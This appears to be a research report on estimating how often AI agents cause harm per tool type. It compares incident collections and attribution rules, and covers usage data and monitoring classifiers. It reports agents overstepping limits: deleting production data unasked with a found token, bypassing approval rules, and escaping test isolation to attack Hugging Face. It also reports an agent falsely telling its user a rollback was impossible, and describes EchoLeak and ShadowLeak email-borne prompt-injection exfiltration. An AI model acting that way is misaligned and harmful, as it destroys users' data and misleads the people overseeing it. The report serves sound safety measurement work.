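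Kumar and colleagues publish no counts by surface. Enkrypt AI's *About AIR* (2026) describes a way to filter the registry by surface and export it in two common data formats, so anyone could produce such counts quickly, though the company asks people to contact it before they reuse the data. These would be counts of publications about products. Enkrypt AI warns that the registry gives no base rates and that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

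The company also tells standards bodies and researchers that they can use the registry to measure trends. Kumar and colleagues, however, treat changes from year to year as changes in which incidents reached the collection. Their reading is safer, because annual totals rise whenever a productive researcher reports more incidents than usual.

There would also be very few incidents to compare. Spread evenly over twelve surfaces, the 81 records with realized harm come to fewer than seven per surface, so one more newspaper story about browser agents could noticeably change their rank.

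The registry is more useful for finding kinds of failure that people might overlook. For instance, Kumar and colleagues use its 92 safety failures to show what is missing from InjecAgent, a test made up entirely of attacks. A company could also read these failures, which happened without an attacker, and check whether its own agents could fail in the same ways.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how interaction between people and agents breaks down. They started with all 3,754 records that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database held on 17 June 2026. To find the ones about agents, they searched for 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates. They read the sources and excluded 255 records because the system was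 not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure was unrelated to the people using or encountering the agent, which left 695 incidents.

Unusually, the researchers also checked what their search had missed. They took a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not picked up, and found that 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for the rest, the search missed about 228 incidents (between 150 and 330, given the sample size) and found roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

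The 23 missed incidents all fit the existing categories, so leaving them out has little effect on a study of how agents fail. It would matter much more for a count of incidents by tool, because an incident with a little-known product and a vague title was more likely to be missed, and little-known products may use different tools from famous ones.

The two databases also overlap little. Among 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AI Incident Database incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. A count from either database alone would miss many publicly known events.

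Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident can belong to more than one. The most common type that arises while the agent is working is "boundary violation" (261 incidents), in which the agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In other types, the user cannot see what the agent is doing, stop it in time, or undo the result.

Each of these types can include incidents involving different tools. Boundary violations include Operator buying eggs through a website and an image generator lightening a student's skin when she had asked for a more professional photograph. Failures that users cannot repair include one by Google's Antigravity agent, which was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted a whole section of a disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A payment or a sent email could also fall into this category.

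The study's concept of an agent is also broader than a count of tool incidents needs. Wang and colleagues deliberately included low-autonomy systems for comparison, and these account for 453 of the 695 incidents (65%). Some of these incidents involve chatbots that only produced text, such as ChatGPT inventing articles and attributing them to the *Guardian*. The 242 high-autonomy incidents also include a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot.

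They did check their coding more thoroughly than Kumar and colleagues. Two people independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for autonomy. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance. So the labels are fairly dependable, but none of them records the tool.

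They also argue that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how someone has set up the agent as well as on the model, which matters for comparing tools. Two companies might give the same agent the same shell, but one requires approval for every command while the other lets the agent work overnight. A single rate for "code execution" would combine the two, and could change simply because more companies stopped asking for approval.

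### The CASE corpus

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 failures to support a proposal for how companies should govern agents. Of these, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from company post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from an MIT collection. The collection includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on products in use, so not all 62 failures caused actual harm.

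The researchers coded each failure by the layer of governance that should have stopped it. The four layers are control of a single agent, control of groups of agents, human oversight, and engineering operations such as monitoring and undoing a bad release. If several layers could have stopped a failure, the researchers assigned it to the earliest. Under this rule, 52 of the 62 failures (84%) fall under control of a single agent, and the researchers acknowledge that the rule pushes failures into that layer. The same layer includes limits on an agent's access to tools, so an agent with too much power over a database would usually get the same code as one with too much power over a shell.

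Language models did the initial coding. Kappa was 0.83 when the same model coded 363 candidates twice with differently worded instructions. It fell to 0.643 when a model from another company used the same instructions as the first. The two companies' models agreed on 331 of the 363 candidates (91%), but two coders would often have agreed by chance because most candidates did not qualify. Based on the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 75%.

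Most of the disagreements were about whether a system had acted autonomously over several steps. After the first author settled them, the corpus grew from 50 incidents to 62. Using a second model thus raised the count by almost a quarter, though the agents' behavior had not changed.

Telukunta and colleagues put most weight on their finding that 51 of the 62 failures (82%) involved more than one layer. This finding depends on the secondary codes, on which the two models hardly agreed. On average, they shared only about 17% of the secondary codes that either model assigned to an incident. The first author settled these differences as well, so the 82% is largely one person's judgment. It may be right, but the evidence for it is much weaker than such a precise figure suggests.

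### METR's list

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is narrower, covering 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. It accompanies METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out in May 2026 according to The Decoder. An agent that knowingly got around a restriction would qualify even if nobody was harmed, but one that deleted the wrong folder through a misunderstanding would not.

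METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests of models' capabilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and chose the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Ranking developers by their number of cases would penalise Anthropic for publishing more than others.

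Each case has a score for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception. METR defined four levels of severity for each, and Claude Opus 4.7 then placed the cases within their levels. Neither score depends on the type of tool.

According to METR, no agent in the 44 listed cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

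### Comparing the four

| Collection | Entries | Main codes | Agreement between coders | Code for tool type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | Realized harm, disclosure class, surface, who acted | Not measured | A field for tool access, always "unknown" |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | 12 types of failure, autonomy | Kappa 0.74 to 0.93 for types, 0.95 for autonomy | No |
| Telukunta and colleagues | 62 | Layer of governance | Kappa 0.83 within one model, 0.643 between two | No |
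| METR | 44 | Overreach, deception | One model does the fine grading | No |

The collections overlap, because Wang and colleagues took incidents from the AI Incident Database, as did Telukunta and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues also searched incident databases. A pattern that appears in several collections may therefore come from the same few news stories.

Researchers could still go back to the sources and code which tool the agent used, at least for accidents where the person affected has published the exact command. Many other reports probably lack that detail. Wang and colleagues considered coding whether an agent needed approval, whether it worked in the background and how widely it could act, but settled for two levels of autonomy because incident reports rarely documented these details consistently.

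## Single cases and the question of which tool to blame

Assigning an incident to a tool type is easy if the agent used only one tool. In the best-known cases the agent used several, and the tool that did the damage was not always the one that led the agent to act. Anyone classifying these incidents therefore needs a rule for choosing one. At least four rules are reasonable, and they give different counts of incidents per tool type.

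### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion at PocketOS is a good test case because the company's founder, Jer Crane, published the exact command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the event to 24 April 2026. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X, it happened in these steps:

1. A Cursor agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.
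2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which is roughly a login that doesn't work.
3. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
4. To do this it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
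5. It used curl to send Railway's API a single request to delete the volume.
6. The API did so without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups went with it.

The next morning, customers arrived at car-rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

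Railway's account differs from Crane's on some important points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Abdelwahab confirms the command and agrees that the token had too much power. But Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab lists three narrower forms of access that customers could have chosen. He concedes that the set-up process made the broadest form of access the easiest to get. Crane also believed that the recent backups no longer existed, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies at another site.

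Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently all of it, by 27 April. The harm was therefore a few days of disruption rather than the permanent loss of three months of bookings. Someone who coded the case from early coverage would get this wrong. The AI Incident Database files the event with Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which came out before the recovery and describes the destruction as irretrievable. The OECD record lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Its 30-hour outage figure may also be a misreading, because Crane's post says he had waited 30 hours for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data.

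### Replit, Kiro and EchoLeak

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent in July 2025 when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and to "panicking" after some database queries came back empty. Fortune doesn't specify whether the commands went through a shell or straight to the database.

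Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in the development environment had deleted data from the live database. Replit then began to separate the two automatically. According to NDTV (2025), Masad also promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. Lemkin recovered his data with Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state.

The case of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, is harder to classify because Amazon disputes the cause. In mid-December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

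In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error. An employee's role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, touched no databases and led to no customer inquiries.

These accounts can both be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the role may have allowed it to. Wang and colleagues give a similar description, in which Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Amazon and its critics mainly disagree about which of these facts to call the cause.

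The disagreement still affects whether the event is counted, because the AI Incident Database leaves out harm that would probably have happened anyway. Amazon's argument shows only that a person could have made the same mistake, which is a much weaker claim than that the harm would probably have happened without the tool. Gizmodo made the same objection.

Even the number of events is disputed. The *Financial Times* reported two, but Amazon called the claim that a second one had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. A list of AWS outages would therefore have at most one entry, while a list of accidents with Amazon's agents might have two.

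Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Even internal documents may not settle what caused an incident. Fortune (2026) describes an Amazon document, prepared for a later meeting about outages, that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon has said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

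EchoLeak, by contrast, has no documented harm to attribute. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to company content, its tendency to follow instructions in text it retrieves, and a way to send a request to the attacker. The researchers made Copilot retrieve data from outside the malicious email and encode it in that request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers.

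Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores are based on what an attacker could do with the flaw, so neither can be used as a measure of damage when estimating losses.

### Four rules of attribution

A coder could assign each case to a tool type by any of these rules:

- Last action. The incident belongs to the tool that carried out the final, harmful step.
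- Trigger. It belongs to the tool through which the agent met whatever set it off, such as an error or a malicious email.
- Resource. It belongs to the tool type that normally works with the thing that suffered the harm. A lost database counts as database access, however the agent deleted it.
- Permission. It belongs to the tool type whose permission, if the agent had lacked it, would have prevented the harm.

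| Case | Last action | Trigger | Resource | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Code execution or API call (a curl command) | Unclear (a failed login) | Database access | API call (the token's right to delete volumes) |
| Replit | Code execution or database access | Database access (empty queries) | Database access | Database access (the right to change live data) |
| Kiro | Code execution or API call | None (engineers assigned the task) | None (a cost-reporting service) | API call (the role's right to delete a live environment) |
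| EchoLeak (no documented harm) | Web request, perhaps not a tool call | API call (retrieving an email) | Database access, loosely (company content) | Web request (the ability to contact outside addresses) |

Several of these codes are judgement calls. The PocketOS command is another curl call, which counts as code execution if classified by the tool's name and as an API call if classified by the command's effect. No public account names the tool Kiro used, so coding it as "API call" under the permission rule assumes that Kiro managed the environment through Amazon's programming interfaces, as software on AWS usually does.

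In EchoLeak, the final request may have gone out when software displayed Copilot's answer, in which case the agent made no tool call at that point. ShadowLeak, a related attack, is easier to classify. Researchers sent an email to an account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, with hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The agent received the instructions through its mail connection and leaked the data by browsing the web.

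The permission rule is also hard to apply because withholding any one of several permissions might have prevented the incident. The deletion would have failed if the PocketOS agent had lacked either the right to delete volumes or access to the file containing the token. Crane blames Railway for the token's powers, so he would presumably choose the first. A security engineer might just as reasonably ask why a coding agent could read that file. Some of the missing protections were not permissions. For example, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not until Railway changed it after the incident.

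### What the choice of rule does to a count

The three cases with actual harm give these totals. A range means that the code for at least one case is ambiguous.

| Rule | API calls | Code execution | Database access | Web browsing | None or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Resource | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Permission | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

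Code execution could account for all three incidents or none, depending on the rule for assigning blame. Database access accounts for the most incidents under the resource rule, and API calls account for the most under the permission rule. Three famous cases can't show which tool type is riskier, but the same ambiguity would remain in a collection of three thousand if coding agents often damage databases through a shell.

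In the earlier invented example, code execution had 60 incidents in 500 million calls and database access had 12 in 50 million, so code execution was half as risky per call. If 20 of the 60 were shell commands that destroyed databases, the resource rule would move them to database access, leaving 40 incidents for code execution and 32 for database access. The rates would become 0.08 and 0.64 per million calls, and the relative risk would drop from 0.5 to 0.125.

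However, this calculation reclassifies the incidents but not the calls. If a shell command that destroys a database counts as database access, then shell commands that use databases safely should count too. If there were 50 million of those, the exposures would be 450 million and 100 million calls, and the relative risk would be about 0.28. Incidents and calls have to be classified by the same rule, or the ratio will be wrong even if every incident is coded perfectly.

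This favours the last-action rule for rates per call, with tools classified by name, because ordinary logs already record tool names. The resource rule would require someone to work out what each command touched. The permission rule needs a different denominator, such as the number of system-years in which agents had permission to delete live data.

For decisions about access, though, the permission rule is the most useful. A company that classified the PocketOS case as "code execution" might take away its agent's shell, when a narrower token would have prevented the deletion and left the agent able to do its job. Recording all four codes for each incident would be sensible, since it adds little work once someone has read the sources.

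### Agents' explanations of their own actions

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether other environments used the same volume. Crane and many headlines presented this answer as a confession.

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A language model explaining an earlier action produces new text and can draw on the session record to do so. Its answer may therefore list the actions correctly without identifying what led to them. An investigator with the logs could check whether the agent had opened the documentation, but would find it harder to check whether it had "guessed" anything. The OECD's summary, which is also machine-written, gives a different explanation, that the agent misinterpreted a routine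 task.

In the Replit case, part of the agent's account was false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

The trigger code for Replit also comes from that agent, whose statement about panicking is the reported basis for treating empty queries as the trigger. Without this statement, the trigger rule would not assign any of the three harmful cases to a tool type. A careful coder would mark such a code as the agent's own claim and check it against the logs.

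### One intrusion and 700 agents

A coder also has to decide how many incidents an event contains. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). People first assumed that one or two agents were responsible. METR's investigation found roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

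The AI Incident Database has one record for the intrusion, but counting victims or agent actions gives very different numbers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two more outside victims, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of a service that OpenAI did not name. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives the number of agent actions that Hugging Face recovered from its records.

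| Counting unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Records in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Outside parties affected | At least 3 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Agent actions that Hugging Face recovered | About 17,600 |

As with exposure, the right unit depends on the decision. For losses per system-year, the incident counts as one event. For a rate per task, each agent that took part counts once, provided that the denominator also counts each agent's task separately. The 17,600 actions could be used for a rate per call only after someone had separated the harmful ones from the rest.

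In a small collection, the choice between counting events and counting agents can easily outweigh everything else. Suppose a registry held 20 other code-execution incidents and its editors coded this one as code execution too. The total would be 21 if they counted events and 720 if they counted agents. The larger number would also make the estimate look far more precise than it is. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, so the 700 attackers did not act independently and are statistically much closer to one observation than to 700.

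Existing records do not use a consistent unit for counting incidents. The AI Incident Database has three records for Anthropic's models breaking into three companies during tests, but only one for Google's Gemini reaching the protected systems of three companies. The editors may have had a good reason, since Anthropic's breaches involved three different models that used different methods. But comparing the two developers by number of records would show three times as many incidents at Anthropic, although each developer's models had reached three companies. Even the rules that Kumar and colleagues use to merge duplicate records depend on deciding where one event ends and the next begins.

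The Hugging Face intrusion would not belong in a base rate for ordinary use, in any of these units. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, so the matching exposure would be other such tests, not the millions of tasks customers give to agents.

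## Usage data from deployed agents

The companies that run models and agent products could measure exposure, the denominator of a base rate, from their logs, and they have published a few figures from them. Researchers without access to these logs have counted what they can find in public registries. Some published figures are therefore counts of available tools, some are counts of installations, and only some are counts of calls. An agent can do harm with a tool only by calling it, so calls are the natural measure of exposure, and counts of tools or installations are rough substitutes.

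### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's study of February 2026 comes closest to a count of exposure. Anthropic drew its 998,481 calls at random from traffic on its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude then labelled each call after reading its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. These were the main results:

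- Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy constraints, so they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. For example, a person's message may appear in the data only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The 80% is probably too high for the same reason, since human approval counts as a safeguard. However, "upper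 bound" is a little too strong, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work at a later stage that was not in the data Claude labeled.

Anthropic's post does not give a direction of error for the 0.8%, and refers readers to an appendix for details of the validation. The effect of each kind of error follows from a short formula:

*q* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Here *q* is the share of calls that Claude labelled irreversible, and *t* is the true share. Claude correctly labels a share *s* of the irreversible calls and wrongly labels a share *f* of the reversible ones as irreversible. If Claude catches every irreversible call but mislabels 0.5% of the reversible ones, the true share is about 0.3%. If it mislabels no reversible calls but misses half of the irreversible ones, the true share is 1.6%. Claude would label more than 99% of calls correctly in both cases, so even a very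 accurate labeller could misestimate the share of such rare calls by a factor of two or more.

Some of the calls were also simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were safety tests. Missing context could make the figure too high or too low. The PocketOS deletion would have looked irreversible from the request alone, but Railway later recovered the data. The 0.8% figure seems more likely to overstate than understate the share of calls that were real and irreversible, because reversible calls are so much more common that mislabeling even a few per thousand would noticeably raise it.

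Irreversible calls are not necessarily harmful. Most emails to customers are what the user wanted, even though they can't be unsent, while the PocketOS deletion did days of damage even though it turned out to be reversible.

Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, which is surprisingly low given how quickly trading can lose money. Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons rather than precise measurements. They are judgements about what could go wrong, so they can't replace a count of recorded incidents.

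### Why fields of work are the wrong categories

The study groups the calls by field of work, not by tool type. According to Cosmic, a software company that reproduced the breakdown, software engineering accounted for 49.7% of calls, back-office automation for 9.1%, marketing for 4.4%, sales for 4.3% and finance for 4.0%.

None of these shares can serve as the denominator for database access or web browsing, because agents in every field use several types of tool. An agent that fixes a bug may run a test, query a database and read a web page, and all three calls count as software engineering.

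If 1% of the software engineering calls and 5% of the others were database queries, database access would make up about 3% of all calls. If the two shares were 10% and 50%, it would make up about 30%. The published breakdown is consistent with both possibilities, which give incident rates per database call that differ by a factor of ten.

The sample can't be used to calculate rates per task either, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, where new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By a user's 750th session, the share is more than 40%. If approval prevents some accidents, the accident rate for Claude Code would depend on how many of its users were new.

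### Tools offered and tools installed

Developers publish many agent tools on MCP servers, where anyone can count them. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, and narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 working entries, which offered the 177,436 tools in his dataset. Such a count shows what developers are building. For example, the number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count doesn't show how many payments agents made, because each tool counts once whether agents call it constantly or never.

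To get closer to actual use, Stein collected download figures from NPM and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install software. He found figures for 3,854 of the servers. The choice between counting tools and counting downloads makes a big difference:

| What the tool does | Share of tools offered | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses data or ideas | 13.4% | 3.3% |
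| Changes something | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Suppose someone had incident counts for tools that change something and for tools that only read. Dividing each count by the number of tools offered would make the relative risk of the first group almost three times as high as dividing by downloads would.

Downloads are still a poor proxy for how often agents call a tool. A company that starts its coding agent on a fresh virtual machine each day may download the same server every time, while a developer may install it once and use it for a year. Servers that run remotely may need no download. Stein warns that the figures might mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones they use routinely.

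He also has to assume that each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a database server has one tool for looking up records and another for deleting tables, both get the same usage figure, even if agents call the first thousands of times and rarely call the second. Dividing the deletion tool's accidents by that inflated figure would make it look safer than it is.

Stein's categories don't match the four tool types well either. His "sensors" class combines database queries with internet search, and his "computer use" class combines automated browsing with control of a mouse and keyboard. Code execution has its own class, but that class also includes ordinary file operations. Just 13 servers account for 79.3% of NPM downloads, and a language model assigned the labels, so one mislabeled popular server could noticeably shift the shares.

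Smithery also records uses of its servers, including those that run remotely. Stein checked the download figures against these data and found that tools for software development and other IT work made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads. Package downloads therefore seem to overstate the share of tool use that is software and IT work.

### Traffic through a model-routing platform

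OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many companies, so it can observe more of the market than a single developer can. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of OpenRouter traffic. Stein cites the finding that tool calling accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025.

Tokens measure the amount of text, so an agent that reads a long manual online uses far more of them than one that deletes a table, even if each makes only one call. Dividing incidents by tokens instead of calls would probably make web browsing look safer and database access look more dangerous.

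According to Antoine Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, the researchers also worked from metadata, such as timing and token counts, and did not inspect the text of prompts and answers. This is good for customers' privacy but makes it hard to tell what a tool did.

According to Stein, a study of Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, reports the occupations that queries relate to and the sites that the agent visits most, such as Google's. Those figures describe what people browse for, but a base rate for web browsing would also need the number of pages opened or tasks completed.

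### Flagged actions in real use

Several developers run software that checks their agents' actions and have published how often it intervenes. These figures look more like base rates because they divide events by use. But the events are flags, and a flag may be a false alarm or may mark an action that the software stopped before it did damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. Users get tired of approving every command and stop paying attention, so in auto mode a classifier decides which actions are safe. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reports that Anthropic tried the full system on 10,000 real tool calls and that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. A base rate needs a sample of real calls like this one, but the 0.4% measures false alarms rather than how often agents misbehave. Anthropic tested whether the classifier caught real problems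 on a separate set of 52 cases. These can't show how often agents misbehave either, because they were chosen for containing misbehavior.

Cursor, the program involved in the PocketOS deletion, has a similar classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. But it reviews only a small share of actions, because lists of permitted commands and isolated environments already cover many of the others. Gomes and McPeak don't give that share. If it were 5%, the classifier would block 0.2% of all actions; at 20%, it would block 0.8%.

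Block rates also depend heavily on the rules. Some of Cursor's business customers saw roughly 40% of actions blocked under earlier, stricter rules, though their agents were probably no more dangerous than anyone else's.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is 50 alerts per million trajectories if there were 20 million trajectories, and about 12 per million if there were 80 million. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI testers who had deliberately provoked the agents, so the rate in ordinary work must have been lower. OpenAI says that the monitor caught every interaction that employees reported separately, though this doesn't show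 whether it caught problems that employees didn't notice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figures closest to actual harm. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

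Neither percentage can be converted to a base rate, because Anthropic doesn't state how many sessions its systems flagged or how many there were in total. If they flagged one manual session in 100, the 6.3% would correspond to 63 severe cases per 100,000 sessions, but if they flagged one in 10,000, it would correspond to fewer than one. Any harm in unflagged sessions would add to these rates.

Even the comparison between the two modes depends on the missing numbers. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but one in 300 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode work for longer. Severe cases would then number about 6 per 100,000 manual sessions and 8 per 100,000 auto-mode sessions, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic's conclusion that auto mode prevents harm may well be correct, but this part of its evidence is weaker than the two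 percentages make it look.

| Source | What it counts | Offered, installed or called | Split by tool type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API study | A sample of calls | Called | No, by field of work |
| Stein, tools | Tools on public servers | Offered | Partly |
| Stein, downloads | Downloads of servers | Installed | Partly |
| *State of AI* | Tokens | Neither offered nor installed, and calls only indirectly | No |
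| gu-log, on auto mode | False alarms in 10,000 calls | Called | No |
| Gomes and McPeak | Blocks among reviewed actions, interruptions among chats | Called, but without totals | No |
| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI | Alerts among agents' trajectories | Tasks or conversations, not calls | No |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions | Severe harm among flagged sessions | Sessions, without totals | No |

Richards et al. and Baumann et al. collected logs of coding agents. These logs show the share of calls that went to a shell, but only for coding work.

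### The table that developers could publish

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every tool request the model writes and usually the result. A company that makes an agent product can also group calls by task, see which calls the user approved and receive complaints when something goes wrong. Cloud providers see the effects of these requests. A hosting company like Railway, for example, knows when a request deleted a customer's database and whether the customer asked for it back the next day. Outsiders have none of this information, and mandatory incident reports would not supply it because they leave out ordinary use.

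The companies would still have to classify some tools from their inputs, because customers choose the names of their own tools and one called "run_task" could do almost anything. Stein compares ways to monitor agents and rates providers' usage data as the best source for broad coverage, but expects that providers do not monitor some of the highest-stakes uses.

Exposure is easier to measure than incidents, because a sample is enough. Anthropic puts the margin of error for every field of work in its sample below half a percentage point, and could presumably do about as well for tool types. Incidents are too rare to count by sampling. At the invented rate of 0.12 per million calls, a random sample of a million calls would most likely contain none. Developers would have to count incidents using complaints, alerts and requests to restore data across all their traffic.

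The smallest useful table would have one row for each tool type and two columns, calls and incidents with confirmed harm, for the same product and period. Three more columns would make it useful for other decisions:

| Column | What it would allow | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | A rate per call | Model developers, makers of agent products |
| Incidents with confirmed harm | The numerator of every rate | Makers of agent products, cloud providers, companies that use agents |
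| Calls that change or delete something | Separate rates for looking things up and altering them | Model developers, makers of agent products |
| Tasks with at least one call | A rate per task | Makers of agent products |
| System-years with permission to use the tool | A rate per system-year | Makers of agent products, companies that use agents |

Anthropic has already published a small part of the data in the last column. It reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets it run shell commands without asking. Since Anthropic can count those users, it could probably also measure how long each rule had been in force.

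The table would need a note on classification, so that a curl command that deletes a database goes in the same row for both incidents and calls. It should also leave out simulated actions or list them separately.

Developers may not want to reveal their total traffic to competitors and investors. Relative risk can be calculated without it, because the total cancels out. In the earlier invented example, code execution had 60 incidents and database access had 12. If the developer's traffic came to a billion calls, it could publish the two tools' shares of that traffic, 50% and 5%, instead of the numbers of calls. The risk of code execution relative to database access would be (60 / 50) / (12 / 5) = 0.5, the same as with the full counts. This works only if the incidents come from the same developer's traffic, so shares from Anthropic could not be combined with a public list of accidents involving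 all developers' agents.

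## Controlled tests of agents with different tools

In a laboratory test, the testers know the total number of runs, the denominator that most usage data lack. If they run an agent 100 times and count the runs that go wrong, they can calculate a true failure rate, with no unreported incidents. But they chose the tasks, the tools and any attacks, so the rate holds only under those conditions.

Prompt injection is a good example. Every trial in such a test contains planted instructions, so the result is the chance that an attack works once the agent has met one. That is only one of three factors in the rate of harm from ordinary use:

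*r* = *a* × *s* × *h*

Here *r* is the number of harmful attacks per call, *a* is the share of calls in which the agent encounters an attack, *s* is the share of those attacks that succeed (which is what tests measure), and *h* is the share of successful attacks that harm somebody.

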